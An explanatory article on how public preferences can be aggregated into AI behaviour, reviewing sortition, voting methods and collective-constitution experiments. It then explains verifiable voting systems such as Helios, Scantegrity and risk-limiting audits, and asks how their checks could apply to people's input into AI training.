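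Chance variation is another obstacle. Leaving out one of 100 people might reduce the frequency of an answer from 40 to 39 per cent, and detecting this reliably would take tens of thousands of answers from each version. The test also requires a judgment about which of two answers each stakeholder prefers. Bachmann and colleagues expect a reward model or something similar to make it, so a system could fail the test because the reward model predicted people's preferences wrongly. They add that the scores would depend heavily on the choice of test inputs, and that no suitable benchmark exists yet.

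### How the choice of participants changes the result

All these tests compare a result with the preferences of the people the developer consulted, who may differ from the people the result affects. If the 100 people are a random sample of a large population, the margin of error on C's 51 per cent is about 10 percentage points, so the sample doesn't show whether most of the population prefers C or B. A larger sample would reduce this error, but it wouldn't correct the bias that arises if certain kinds of people are more likely to take part.

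Weighting can correct some imbalances. Suppose 60 of the 100 people are under 40, and 36 of them prefer C to B, while 15 of the 40 older people do. If half the population is under 40, each younger person's preference should count about 0.83 times and each older person's 1.25 times. C's support then falls from 51 to 48.75 per cent, and B wins.

This assumes that the older people who took part resemble those who didn't. Demographic categories are a rough guide to people's views. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters in the same demographic group agreed about which chatbot answers were toxic. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two panels with identical demographics could therefore want quite different things.

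Organisers choose the members of a citizen panel by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. The members usually hear evidence and discuss it before deciding, so a panel can show what people would want after some thought, while a survey records what they want now. Because a panel is small, a few unusual members can affect the result.

### An experiment with a randomly chosen panel

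*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrowed the selection method without the discussion. It used PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from several countries rated chatbot answers and gave details about themselves, and aimed to train models on ratings from a group that resembled the adult population of the United States.

The panel had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all of them had 145 members. Many panels would have met the quotas, so a lottery chose between them. The researchers designed the lottery to make the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This keeps people in scarce categories from having almost no chance of selection.

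They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, on different sets of comparisons:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| All raters, weighted by their chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own US subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| One panel chosen by lottery | 145 | 5,737 |

To compare the models, the researchers used the 75 principles from Anthropic's experiment with the American public. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions about each principle, for a total of 3,000. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers presented in a different random order each time.

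The panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8 per cent of comparisons and the US subset's model in 57.6 per cent. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models, though the gaps were narrower.

These results support using representative raters, but they don't isolate the effect of representativeness. Apart from the deliberate weights, the panel and weighted versions also gave each rater the same total influence, however many comparisons they made. The unweighted version gave more influence to people who made more comparisons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from equalising raters' influence.

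The gap between the panel and the weighted model is also puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective is the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause, the two models should have performed more similarly. The main experiment used only one panel, which may have done unusually well by chance. Training also reused each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, but the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training to allow for this.

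The panel matched the United States more closely in demographics than in location, since only 56 of its 145 members were there and 27 were in the United Kingdom. No human judged the answers. The experiment also didn't measure any of the five meanings of "reflects" directly, because it compared the models with principles that a different group had approved.

### Quadratic and weighted voting on AI behaviour

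The form of the ballot affects how much each participant can express. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues compared two forms of voting on how a model should interpret political videos. In weighted voting, people divide tokens between the options, and each token counts as one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes an option gets from each person is the square root of the number of tokens they give it, so 1 token gives one vote, 4 give two and 81 give nine.

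Both methods let people express strength of preference, so both can fail the majority test. Suppose each of the 51 people who prefer C to B spends 1 token on C, and each of the 49 who prefer B spends 81 on B. B wins by 3,969 votes to 51 under weighted voting and by 441 to 51 under quadratic voting. Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of spending heavily, but it rewards duplicate accounts. A person who spends 100 tokens from one account gets 10 votes, but gets 20 by splitting them evenly across four accounts.

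The study's 114 participants were all users of generative AI in the United States. They watched a model interpret a six-minute clip of a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and voted on four options taken from pilot studies. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two voting methods, with either equal tokens or a split in which 20 per cent of people held 80 per cent of the tokens. Under that split, each favoured participant had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, which quadratic voting reduces to four times as many votes.

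| Voting method and tokens | More specific facts | Analyse speakers' emotions | Add a user feedback loop | Keep the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, unequal | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted, unequal | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

The percentages show how participants divided their tokens on average, and some participants left part of their allowance unspent. The order of the options is the same in every row. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but these figures don't show that. Each group had only 27 to 30 members, so even the ten-point gap between the two quadratic groups in support for more specific facts could easily be due to chance. The averages also count each person's percentages equally, so they don't show how the extra tokens affected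 the final count.

The evidence is clearer on what participants thought of the process. On a five-point scale, quadratic voting raised their confidence that the distribution of power wouldn't produce an unexpected outcome by about 0.48 points, and equal tokens raised it by 0.40. But general satisfaction was similar in all four groups, and highest under quadratic voting with unequal tokens. Participants didn't know which group they were in, so those with little power may not have realised it. Some doubted that their votes would ever change a model.

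### Rules written by the public

In all these cases, somebody else writes the options. Three projects from 2023 and 2024 instead started with people's own words. Their models are now old, but their ways of combining opinions are still relevant.

In Anthropic's constitution experiment, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, 1,002 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's. The sample was broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers couldn't balance it by race because the survey company didn't track that. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so most of them saw only a fraction of the statements.

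The software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. For example, if 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the team would leave this statement out, even though about 88 per cent of all participants would agree with it.

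Every statement that passed had the estimated support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group. The method therefore measured a strict form of agreement with the majority for each rule separately. It didn't give groups proportional weight, so a view that only the smaller group held would be left out.

The organisers made many of the important choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of which came directly from principles in the company's own constitution. They moderated and merged the participants' statements, then reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. They kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the company's constitution, rather than judging how much agreement was enough. They left the model to settle conflicts between the resulting principles.

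A model can follow the wishes of the people consulted while giving answers less like theirs. On a test based on opinion surveys, the trained model matched the answers of American political groups slightly less well than the model trained on the company's constitution did. It trailed by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal, which the researchers think is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Declining could still be what participants wanted, because they had asked for an impartial assistant.

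Nobody measured how closely the model followed the individual rules. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating AI constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated this for any model trained on a constitution.

### A set of statements that represents everyone

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, aimed for proportional weight. Their method produces several statements, each expressing a complete point of view, instead of one text that everyone could accept. A language model uses what a person has written to predict how well any statement would represent them. It also writes new statements to suit a given group.

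For 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rated it highest, and repeats the process with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on. This avoids choosing a statement that a few people love and the rest of its group only tolerate.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. It fails if 20 or more people all got statements they rated below some level, when they could all have had the same statement rated at that level or higher. Suppose the 26 people who rank C first are equally keen on it. If all five statements were versions of A or B, they would have a valid complaint, because there are more than 20 of them and C would suit them all better. The 15 people who rank A, B, C in that order would be too few to demand a statement of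 their own.

The researchers collected written opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans. The model produced five statements, and the researchers showed them to a new sample of 100 people. After matching each statement to 20 people, they found that 84 of the 100 felt their assigned statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented, the midpoint of the scale. This is good evidence of proportional representation, particularly because the people who judged the statements hadn't supplied the original opinions. But people may call a statement excellent even if another would have represented them better, so the survey can't confirm that the formal guarantee held.

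The guarantee assumes that the language model always predicts correctly and always finds the best statement. A follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows for errors. If predicted ratings are off by at most β and the generated statements fall short of the best by at most δ, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ. If both errors are half a point, a large group could end up 1.5 points worse off than the error-free guarantee allows. Other errors increase the size a group must reach before the guarantee protects it.

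Five statements can describe public opinion well, but when an assistant can give only one answer, a developer would still have to choose among the statements or use them in turn.

### One statement for the whole group

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find a single statement that a group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes tests with small groups in the United Kingdom that discussed issues such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each person first writes an opinion. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

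The experiments involved 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided afterwards, but that reading each other's opinions alone didn't reduce division.

The study mainly measured endorsement, which is closest to agreement with the majority. It also examined how far minority opinions affected the wording, and found that the statements "prominently incorporated dissenting voices". That is relevant to proportional weight, but a text can include someone's objection without the objection affecting a decision. Participants had more control over editing than in Anthropic's experiment because they could criticise a draft before the final version. However, the researchers still supplied the questions and trained the system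 to maximise the group's approval.

A result is harder to judge when participants change their minds. If people agree with a statement after discussing it, they may have found a position they really share, or the system's wording may have persuaded them. A developer who measures agreement only at the end can't tell which happened.

### What developers have done with public input since 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec and reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, it published the results of its collective alignment survey. OpenAI had told a reasoning model to apply the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'.

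People agreed with this automated ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is an average, so it doesn't show who disagreed. The figure would be the same if everyone agreed with four rankings out of five, or if four-fifths of people agreed with every ranking and the remaining fifth agreed with none. The second case would be a serious failure of proportional weight. OpenAI said it had concentrated on preferences shared across the group and hoped to study disagreement in future work.

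The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it interpreted the document. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because it had already learned what people like. The exercise tested the written rules, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI's deployed models follow them.

OpenAI used the largest disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. The company said it was less likely to change rules that take priority over others in response to public input, so the public had the least say over those rules. OpenAI also said, reasonably, that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert input, because participants had judged specific prompts without necessarily considering wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI published the participants'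 responses, and its researchers released the CoVal criteria in 2026. The company said in a later post that it is investing in mechanisms such as collective alignment.

Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution itself, with comments from outside reviewers. Its experiment with the American public is still a clearer example of using people's own proposals to train a model.

Such cases seem to be rare outside these companies too. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 projects in which affected people had a documented way to influence an AI system. These people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often helped develop or train the model. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and relied on public documents, so the catalogue probably misses many projects elsewhere.

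### What summaries leave out

All these exercises condensed a large amount of text or data into something short enough to use. Beth Simone Noveck, who writes about technology and government, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026) that this is never neutral, because a person or a model selects which views stay visible. She is mainly concerned with governments using AI to summarise public comments, but developers have the same problem.

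A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A report on the 100 people could accurately say that 60 of them prefer a balanced answer to one that takes a position. Readers would not learn from this that taking a position is the most common first choice. If the report added that most people also accept an answer based only on the pilot schemes, it would leave out the 23 people who rank that answer last.

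The evidence doesn't show that AI summaries always leave out dissent. The Habermas Machine included it, and the five statements on abortion left almost nobody feeling unrepresented. But in both cases the researchers designed the method to take account of different views and checked the result with people. An ordinary instruction to summarise 10,000 comments includes neither precaution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that relatively few studies have tested how well language models perform such tasks.

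Noveck proposes five standards for AI-assisted listening:

- It should be faithful to what people actually said.
- It should preserve disagreement.
- Readers should be able to trace each claim back to the evidence.
- The people it describes should be able to contest it.
- It should have a clear connection to a decision.

An organiser can easily print the number of supporters and opponents beside each point, and report any view held by more than a chosen share of people. For the 100 people, a threshold of 20 per cent would keep all three answers in the summary. Asking a fresh sample whether the summary represents them, as Fish and colleagues did, takes more work but can reveal views that the summary missed.

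Letting participants contest a summary is harder, because they have to see it while the organisers can still change it. The Habermas Machine allowed this in small groups. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals, so anyone whose view it had misread couldn't object before the internal review.

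## How voters check that their votes were counted

A participant in a public consultation usually has to trust the organisers' account of what people said. Voters are often in the same position, because they cannot tell from the result whether it includes their vote.

The simplest way to let voters check is to publish everyone's name next to their vote. Each voter can look up their own entry, and anyone can add up the list. As Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014) point out in *End-to-end verifiability*, a guide for election officials and other non-specialists, voters then don't have to trust the authorities, although they do have to trust each other to check their own entries. But publishing the list also ends the secret ballot, so an employer could look up how the staff voted, and someone buying votes could confirm that the sellers had voted as agreed.

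Replacing names with pseudonyms helps only a little, because people can still reveal their pseudonyms for money or under pressure. The organisers could also cheat by giving the same pseudonym to two people they expect to vote the same way. Both people would find an entry that matches their vote, and the organisers could fill the spare entry with a vote of their own.

### Three checks and a register

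Systems with end-to-end verifiability encrypt votes so that only the holder of a secret key can read them. The organisers post the encrypted votes on a bulletin board, a public record that looks the same to everyone. Three checks then cover a vote's path from the voter to the result.

| Check | What it establishes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The encrypted vote contains the voter's real choice | The voter, while voting |
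| Recorded as cast | The same encrypted vote is on the bulletin board | The voter, or a helper with the voter's receipt, after voting |
| Tallied as recorded | The announced result matches the encrypted votes on the board | Anyone, after the count |

An election can pass all three checks and still include fake votes. If the organisers add votes in the names of people who stayed at home, the genuine voters still find their own votes and the total still matches the board. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, therefore list a separate property, eligibility verifiability, which means that an observer can confirm that every vote came from an entitled voter.

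Each encrypted vote can be posted beside the voter's name, so that anyone can compare the board with the electoral register. This reveals who voted, but not how they voted. It also relies on the register being accurate. If Eli is registered under four names, checking the board won't expose him. Dana can't use any of these checks to find out whether the voting rule was fair, because they would confirm a plurality result and a Borda result equally well.

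### A vote in Helios, step by step

Helios is a web-based voting system that Ben Adida released in 2008, and many universities and associations have used it. It encrypts votes with a method called ElGamal, which you can follow by hand if the numbers are small. Suppose Dana, Eli and a third voter, Farah, are voting on whether the assistant should take a position. Dana and Farah vote yes, which counts as 1, and Eli votes no, which counts as 0.

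All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The organisers choose a secret key, 7, and publish 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. To encrypt a vote v, the voter's device picks a random number r from 0 to 10 and calculates the pair

(2^r, 2^v × 13^r)

| Voter | Vote | Random number | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 2 | (4, 16) |
| Eli | 0 | 5 | (9, 4) |
| Farah | 1 | 7 | (13, 18) |

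For Dana, 2² is 4, and 2 × 13² is 338, which leaves a remainder of 16. The random numbers make the two yes votes look different. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trying powers of 2 until one left a remainder of 13. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast enough method for finding the key at that size.

Dana can't see from (4, 16) whether her device encrypted a yes, but she can test it with a Benaloh challenge. The device displays the encrypted vote, or a short fingerprint of it, before Dana decides whether to cast it or challenge it. If she challenges it, the device has to reveal the random number, 2, and Dana can repeat the calculation with software from anyone she trusts. A no vote with the same random number would have produced (4, 8). The device couldn't make that look like a yes by giving a different number, because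 only 2 produces the 4.

Dana then discards the opened vote, because anyone who knows its random number can read it. She asks for a fresh encryption, which she can again cast or challenge, so she never tests the vote she casts. The method still works because corrupted software has to alter a vote before she enters her choice to cast or challenge it, and each alteration risks exposure.

After voting, Dana looks for her fingerprint on the bulletin board. If it is missing or different, something went wrong after the vote left her device. This check fails if the organisers show Dana a version of the board that includes her vote and show everybody else a version that doesn't, so observers need to save copies of the board and compare them.

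Anyone can now add up the votes without decrypting them, by multiplying the first numbers together and the second numbers together:

- 4 × 9 × 13 = 468, which leaves 8
- 16 × 4 × 18 = 1,152, which leaves 2

Multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents, so the pair (8, 2) is an encryption of 1 + 0 + 1. To decrypt it, the organisers raise 8 to the power of their secret key, 7, which leaves 12. The total is the number t for which 2^t × 12 leaves 2. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would leave 12, 1, 2 and 4, so there were two yes votes. Nobody has decrypted an individual vote, but with only three voters, Eli can work out from the total that the other two voted yes.

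Eli could sabotage this method by encrypting −2, which would cancel both yes votes. To prevent this, every encrypted vote comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the vote is either 0 or 1 and reveals nothing else about it.

The organisers need a similar proof for the decryption. If they falsely announced 1 instead of 12, the total would come out as one yes vote. They have to show that the same secret power turns 2 into 13 and 8 into 12, without revealing that the power is 7:

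1. They pick a random number, say 4, and publish 2⁴ and 8⁴, which leave 16 and 2.
2. They receive an unpredictable challenge, say 3.
3. They reply with the random number plus the challenge times the key, 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so they subtract 22 and send 3.
4. Anyone can confirm that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder, 8, and that 8³ and 2 × 12³ both leave 6.

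If the announced value were false, the organisers could answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of receiving that challenge is negligible. The random number keeps the reply from revealing the key. Helios calculates the challenge from the published values using a hash function, so anyone can check the proof long after the election. A hash function turns data into a number that nobody can predict or control.

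The key that decrypts the total could also decrypt Dana's vote, so it is safer to divide it among several trustees, none of whom ever has the whole key. If three trustees hold shares of 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7, each can raise 8 to the power of their own share. The results are 8, 18 and 2, and multiplying them leaves 12.

### Shuffling votes instead of adding them

Encrypted addition suits yes-or-no questions, but is awkward for rankings and doesn't work for write-in names. The main alternative is mixing, in which the trustees take turns disguising and shuffling the encrypted votes, and decrypt them only once nobody can link them to voters.

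For example, a trustee can disguise Dana's vote by multiplying its first number by 2 and its second by 13. This turns (4, 16) into (8, 1), which is what her device would have produced with the random number 3. The new pair still means yes, but it no longer matches the entry beside her name. Ali and Murray describe an older version by the cryptographer David Chaum, in which the voting machine encrypts the vote in several layers and each trustee removes one layer before shuffling. In both versions, a single trustee who keeps their shuffle secret is enough to hide which vote came from which voter.

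A trustee could also replace votes while shuffling them, so each trustee has to prove that the same votes came out as went in. In one method, each trustee shuffles the votes twice. Then, for each vote between the two shuffles, the trustee must reveal either where it came from or where it went, chosen at random. Nobody can follow a vote through both shuffles, but each replaced vote has about a 50 per cent chance of being detected. A trustee who replaced ten votes would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding detection.

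Mixing publishes every ballot in full, without names, so anyone can count them under any rule. Long ballots can still identify people. Twenty candidates can be ranked in more than two quintillion orders, so a vote buyer could tell someone to put one candidate first and the rest in an unusual order, then look for that order in the published list.

Paper elections have a similar problem. Some American counties release a file of every ballot, without voters' names, so that outsiders can verify the result. A 2026 post in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "voting"* mentions a known vulnerability that involves combining this file with the list of early voters.

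### Why the proof must not convince a vote buyer

Dana's entry on the bulletin board doesn't show how she voted. But if she extracts the random number from her device and gives it to a vote buyer, the buyer can repeat the calculation and confirm that she voted yes. A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted. Helios is not receipt-free, and Adida intended it for elections with little risk of coercion, such as those of clubs and student governments.

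According to Ali and Murray, early designs gave voters receipts that let them track their votes. In 1994 two pairs of researchers independently pointed out that such receipts would help people sell their votes, and several later systems abandoned receipts. Chaum reintroduced them in 2004 with Votegrity, in which a machine in a polling booth prints two strips of dots. Each strip looks random on its own, but the two overlaid show the voter's choice. The voter picks one strip to take home and the machine shreds the other.

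Someone who has seen both strips together knows which vote the receipt represents. A vote buyer sees only random dots and has to take the voter's word for how they voted. The voter's choice of which strip to keep also tests the machine. If the machine has altered one strip to change the vote, the voter has about an even chance of keeping that strip, and the alteration will then show up when officials check the receipts.

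Receipt-freeness doesn't stop every kind of pressure. Someone could order Dana not to vote, take her login details, or make her pick an option at random. Coercion resistance is a stronger property that lets a voter cast a free vote while appearing to obey. In 2005, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed achieving it by letting voters hand over fake credentials whose votes the system silently discards. Voters then have to keep track of which credentials are real and which are fake.

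Publishing encrypted votes also creates a long-term risk, because anyone can save a copy and decrypt it if the encryption later fails. Dasgupta (2026) reports in *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline* that in December 2026 three US security agencies and nine large technology companies told organisations to replace some common encryption much sooner than planned. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a vote posted beside someone's name may need to stay secret for the rest of that person's life.

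### How many people need to check

Not everyone has to check for cheating to come to light. If each voter checks with probability p, and someone alters d votes, the chance that at least one affected voter checks is

1 − (1 − p)^d

If each voter checks with probability p, an altered vote goes unnoticed with probability 1 − p, and d altered votes all go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^d. If 1 per cent of voters check and someone alters 300 votes, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. With 100 altered votes, it is 63 per cent.

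This is reassuring for a large election, but much less so for a small one. Among the 100 people ranking answers, C beats B by 51 to 49, so switching two votes would reverse the result. If 1 per cent of people checked their votes, the chance of detecting the switch would be about 2 per cent. About 78 per cent would have to check to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to check, and that someone altering votes can't predict who will. If people over 70 never checked, someone could alter only their votes without any risk of being caught. The formula also assumes that everyone who checks an altered vote notices the problem. If only half of them did, the 95 per cent chance would fall to 78 per cent. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that nobody believes a voter who reports an error.

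Ali and Murray report that only a very small percentage of voters verified their votes in trials. In Estonian elections, people can use a phone to check an internet vote soon after casting it, and official statistics show that they checked roughly 3 to 5 per cent of internet votes from 2013 to 2019. If 4 per cent of votes were checked at random, an attempt to alter 74 votes would have a 95 per cent chance of being detected. Checking probably isn't random, since people who are comfortable with technology are more likely to do it.

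Many people also struggle to use these systems. In 2014 Claudia Acemyan and colleagues asked 37 people to vote in a laboratory with Helios and two paper-based systems, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II. The participants successfully cast only 58 per cent of their ballots and managed to verify their votes even less often. Telling everyone to check their vote won't help much if many of them can't complete the steps.

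### Auditing the outcome

A risk-limiting audit checks whether the right option won, without tracking any individual's vote. Officials draw paper ballots at random and examine them by hand until they have strong evidence for the reported winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing to correct a wrong result.

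Suppose the reported result is 60 per cent for B and 40 per cent for A. In one common method, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.2 for each B ballot they draw and by 0.8 for each A ballot, and they stop when it reaches 20. If the true result were a tie, each ballot would multiply the score by 1 on average, and the score would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance would be lower if A had won.

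If the reported 60–40 result is correct, this takes about 150 ballots on average, whether the electorate is a town or a country. A 51–49 result takes about 15,000 because the multipliers are only 1.02 and 0.98.

An audit like this requires no extra steps from voters, but it can't tell Dana whether her own ballot was in the box. Benaloh and colleagues note that auditors also need evidence that the paper records are intact and complete, which is hard to provide for ballots cast remotely. They add that an audit may convince only the people who watched it or who trust those who did.

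When a machine prints the ballot, the paper may not show what the voter chose. In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters would notice, using machines that deliberately printed a wrong choice. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Even a perfect audit of those ballots would have accepted the wrong choices, because an audit checks the count against the paper.

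### Takoma Park

Scantegrity II combines paper ballots with end-to-end verification. In November 2009, 1,728 people in Takoma Park, Maryland, used it to elect their mayor and city council by instant runoff. Benaloh and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the town was still the only place in the United States to have used true end-to-end verification in a binding government election.

Voters filled in ovals on a paper ballot, as they would for an ordinary scanner, but a special pen revealed a short code printed in invisible ink inside each oval they marked. Voters could write down the codes and the ballot's serial number and compare them with those on a public website. The codes differed from ballot to ballot, so the website didn't show whom anyone had chosen. Voters could also test unused ballots to check that the printed codes matched the right candidates.

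The codes also helped to settle disputes. A person who falsely claimed that the organisers had dropped their vote would have to guess the code for the oval they said they had marked. If a code is any two letters, a guess has a 1 in 676 chance of being right, so a few false accusers could still succeed if thousands tried. But a valid code would give officials a reason to investigate, whereas a complaint without one might only be an attempt to discredit the election.

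The town also counted the paper ballots by hand, so its result didn't depend on the cryptography alone. This was a small election with researchers present, so it doesn't show that ordinary poll workers could run the same procedures across a large country.

### Two elections that officials could not decrypt

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios for its 2025 election of three directors and four officers. It split the decryption key among three trustees and needed all three shares to obtain the result, but one trustee lost his. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain or verify the outcome.

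In the small example, if the trustee with the share of 4 loses it, the other two can only calculate 8 × 18, which leaves a remainder of 6 instead of the 12 they need. Every voter could find their encrypted vote on the bulletin board, and the votes were probably all correct, but nobody could count them.

The association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election*. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. In such a scheme, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each trustee holding a different point on the line. Any two trustees can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but a single point gives no information about where the line crosses. This also means that two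 trustees could secretly read individual votes, although they still couldn't prove a false total.

A similar failure affected a national referendum in Switzerland on 8 March 2026, when officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't open 2,048 electronic votes. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* reports that officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked. The votes came mostly from Swiss citizens living abroad, some of whom asked for another way to vote and learned it was too late. The authorities didn't expect the missing votes to affect the result.

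Prosecutors opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud, and Basel suspended electronic voting until the end of the year (Swissinfo, *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*). Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a security researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the system, argues that the sticks probably held the passwords from which officials derive the decryption key. The researcher suspects that somebody made the sticks erase themselves by repeatedly entering a wrong PIN. This is speculation, though it seems unlikely that three sticks would fail together by accident.

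### The dispute over internet voting

In January 2026, 21 computer scientists signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. They include Ronald Rivest, Philip Stark, Vanessa Teague and Poorvi Vora, four of the six people who wrote the 2014 guide to end-to-end verifiability. That guide had already called the risks of internet voting very substantial.

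Their main concern is that one person with malicious software could alter a huge number of internet votes from anywhere in the world. The software could be on voters' phones, the election server, or the office computers that print the votes for counting. Anyone can tamper with a few paper ballots, but tampering with many takes a large operation that is likely to leave evidence.

The signatories argue that verification doesn't solve this problem. An infected phone can display false results from the checking app, so voters have to run the app on a separate device, and few will bother. The signatories also object to the Benaloh challenge because it lets voters check only the votes they discard, not the one they cast, which most voters find odd.

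I think their objection about disputes is the hardest to answer. If someone alters 300 votes and 1 per cent of voters check, about three people will find a problem. Election officials can't cancel an election because three people say, without proof, that their phones changed their votes, since any three liars could then stop an election. The 95 per cent chance of detection is of little use unless a voter can prove the error to somebody else, as the codes in Takoma Park partly allowed.

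The statement was a response to VoteSecure, open-source software that the Mobile Voting Foundation commissioned from the company Free & Fair. Teague and Olivier Pereira had found a way to steal votes through a "clash attack", which directs two voters to the same record, like the trick with shared pseudonyms. The critics also say VoteSecure lets people check a vote and then cast it. A voter could therefore extract the random number and sell the vote, as Dana could with Helios.

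Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free & Fair replied that they share many of the critics' goals but disagree about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised. The critics treat this as an admission of defeat, but it is also a reasonable point about the alternatives, because people who vote by post at home can also be pressured, and postal votes from abroad often arrive late. Benaloh and colleagues argue that verification helps most in the most vulnerable voting systems. This is a much stronger reason to add checks where internet voting already exists than to introduce internet voting elsewhere.

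A commenter on the critics' statement, who leads development of another voting protocol called DAVINCI, agrees that no cryptography can fully protect an infected phone. He suggests starting with lower-stakes decisions than national elections. That seems sensible where few people have a reason to attack the vote and the organisers can easily rerun it, as the IACR did.

Switzerland is expanding its trials of electronic voting. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* reports that five cantons offered it in the referendum of 29 November 2026, while Basel's trial remained suspended. Graubünden plans to offer it to about two-thirds of its voters from February 2027. Swiss Post runs the system and invites outsiders to attack it every year. In 2026 they reported six flaws and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026).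 None was critical, though Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that one was high-risk. These tests are good evidence about Swiss Post's software, but they don't cover voters' own phones or the USB sticks each canton looks after.

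## Checking that input to an AI system was counted

If the developer only wanted to count the 100 rankings and use the winning answer, it could run the count as a verifiable election. Checking that each person's input was counted is much harder when the developer trains a model on people's judgements, because training is a long computation that produces billions of numbers instead of a total.

The three election checks still have rough equivalents.

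| In an election | In an AI system | What Dana would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The developer recorded the judgement she meant to give | A chance to see the record and correct it |
| Recorded as cast | The training data includes that record | Proof that her record belongs to a dataset fixed before training |
| Tallied as recorded | The developer applied its stated rule to that data | Proof of the training computation |

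The first check is simple when Dana clicks one of two answers, because she can compare the stored record with what she clicked. It is harder when a language model interviews her and writes down what she seems to want. She has to read that text herself, as users of the HABERMOLT platform can, because a cryptographic match would only confirm that the system had stored what the model wrote. The same applies to an AI delegate that votes for her.

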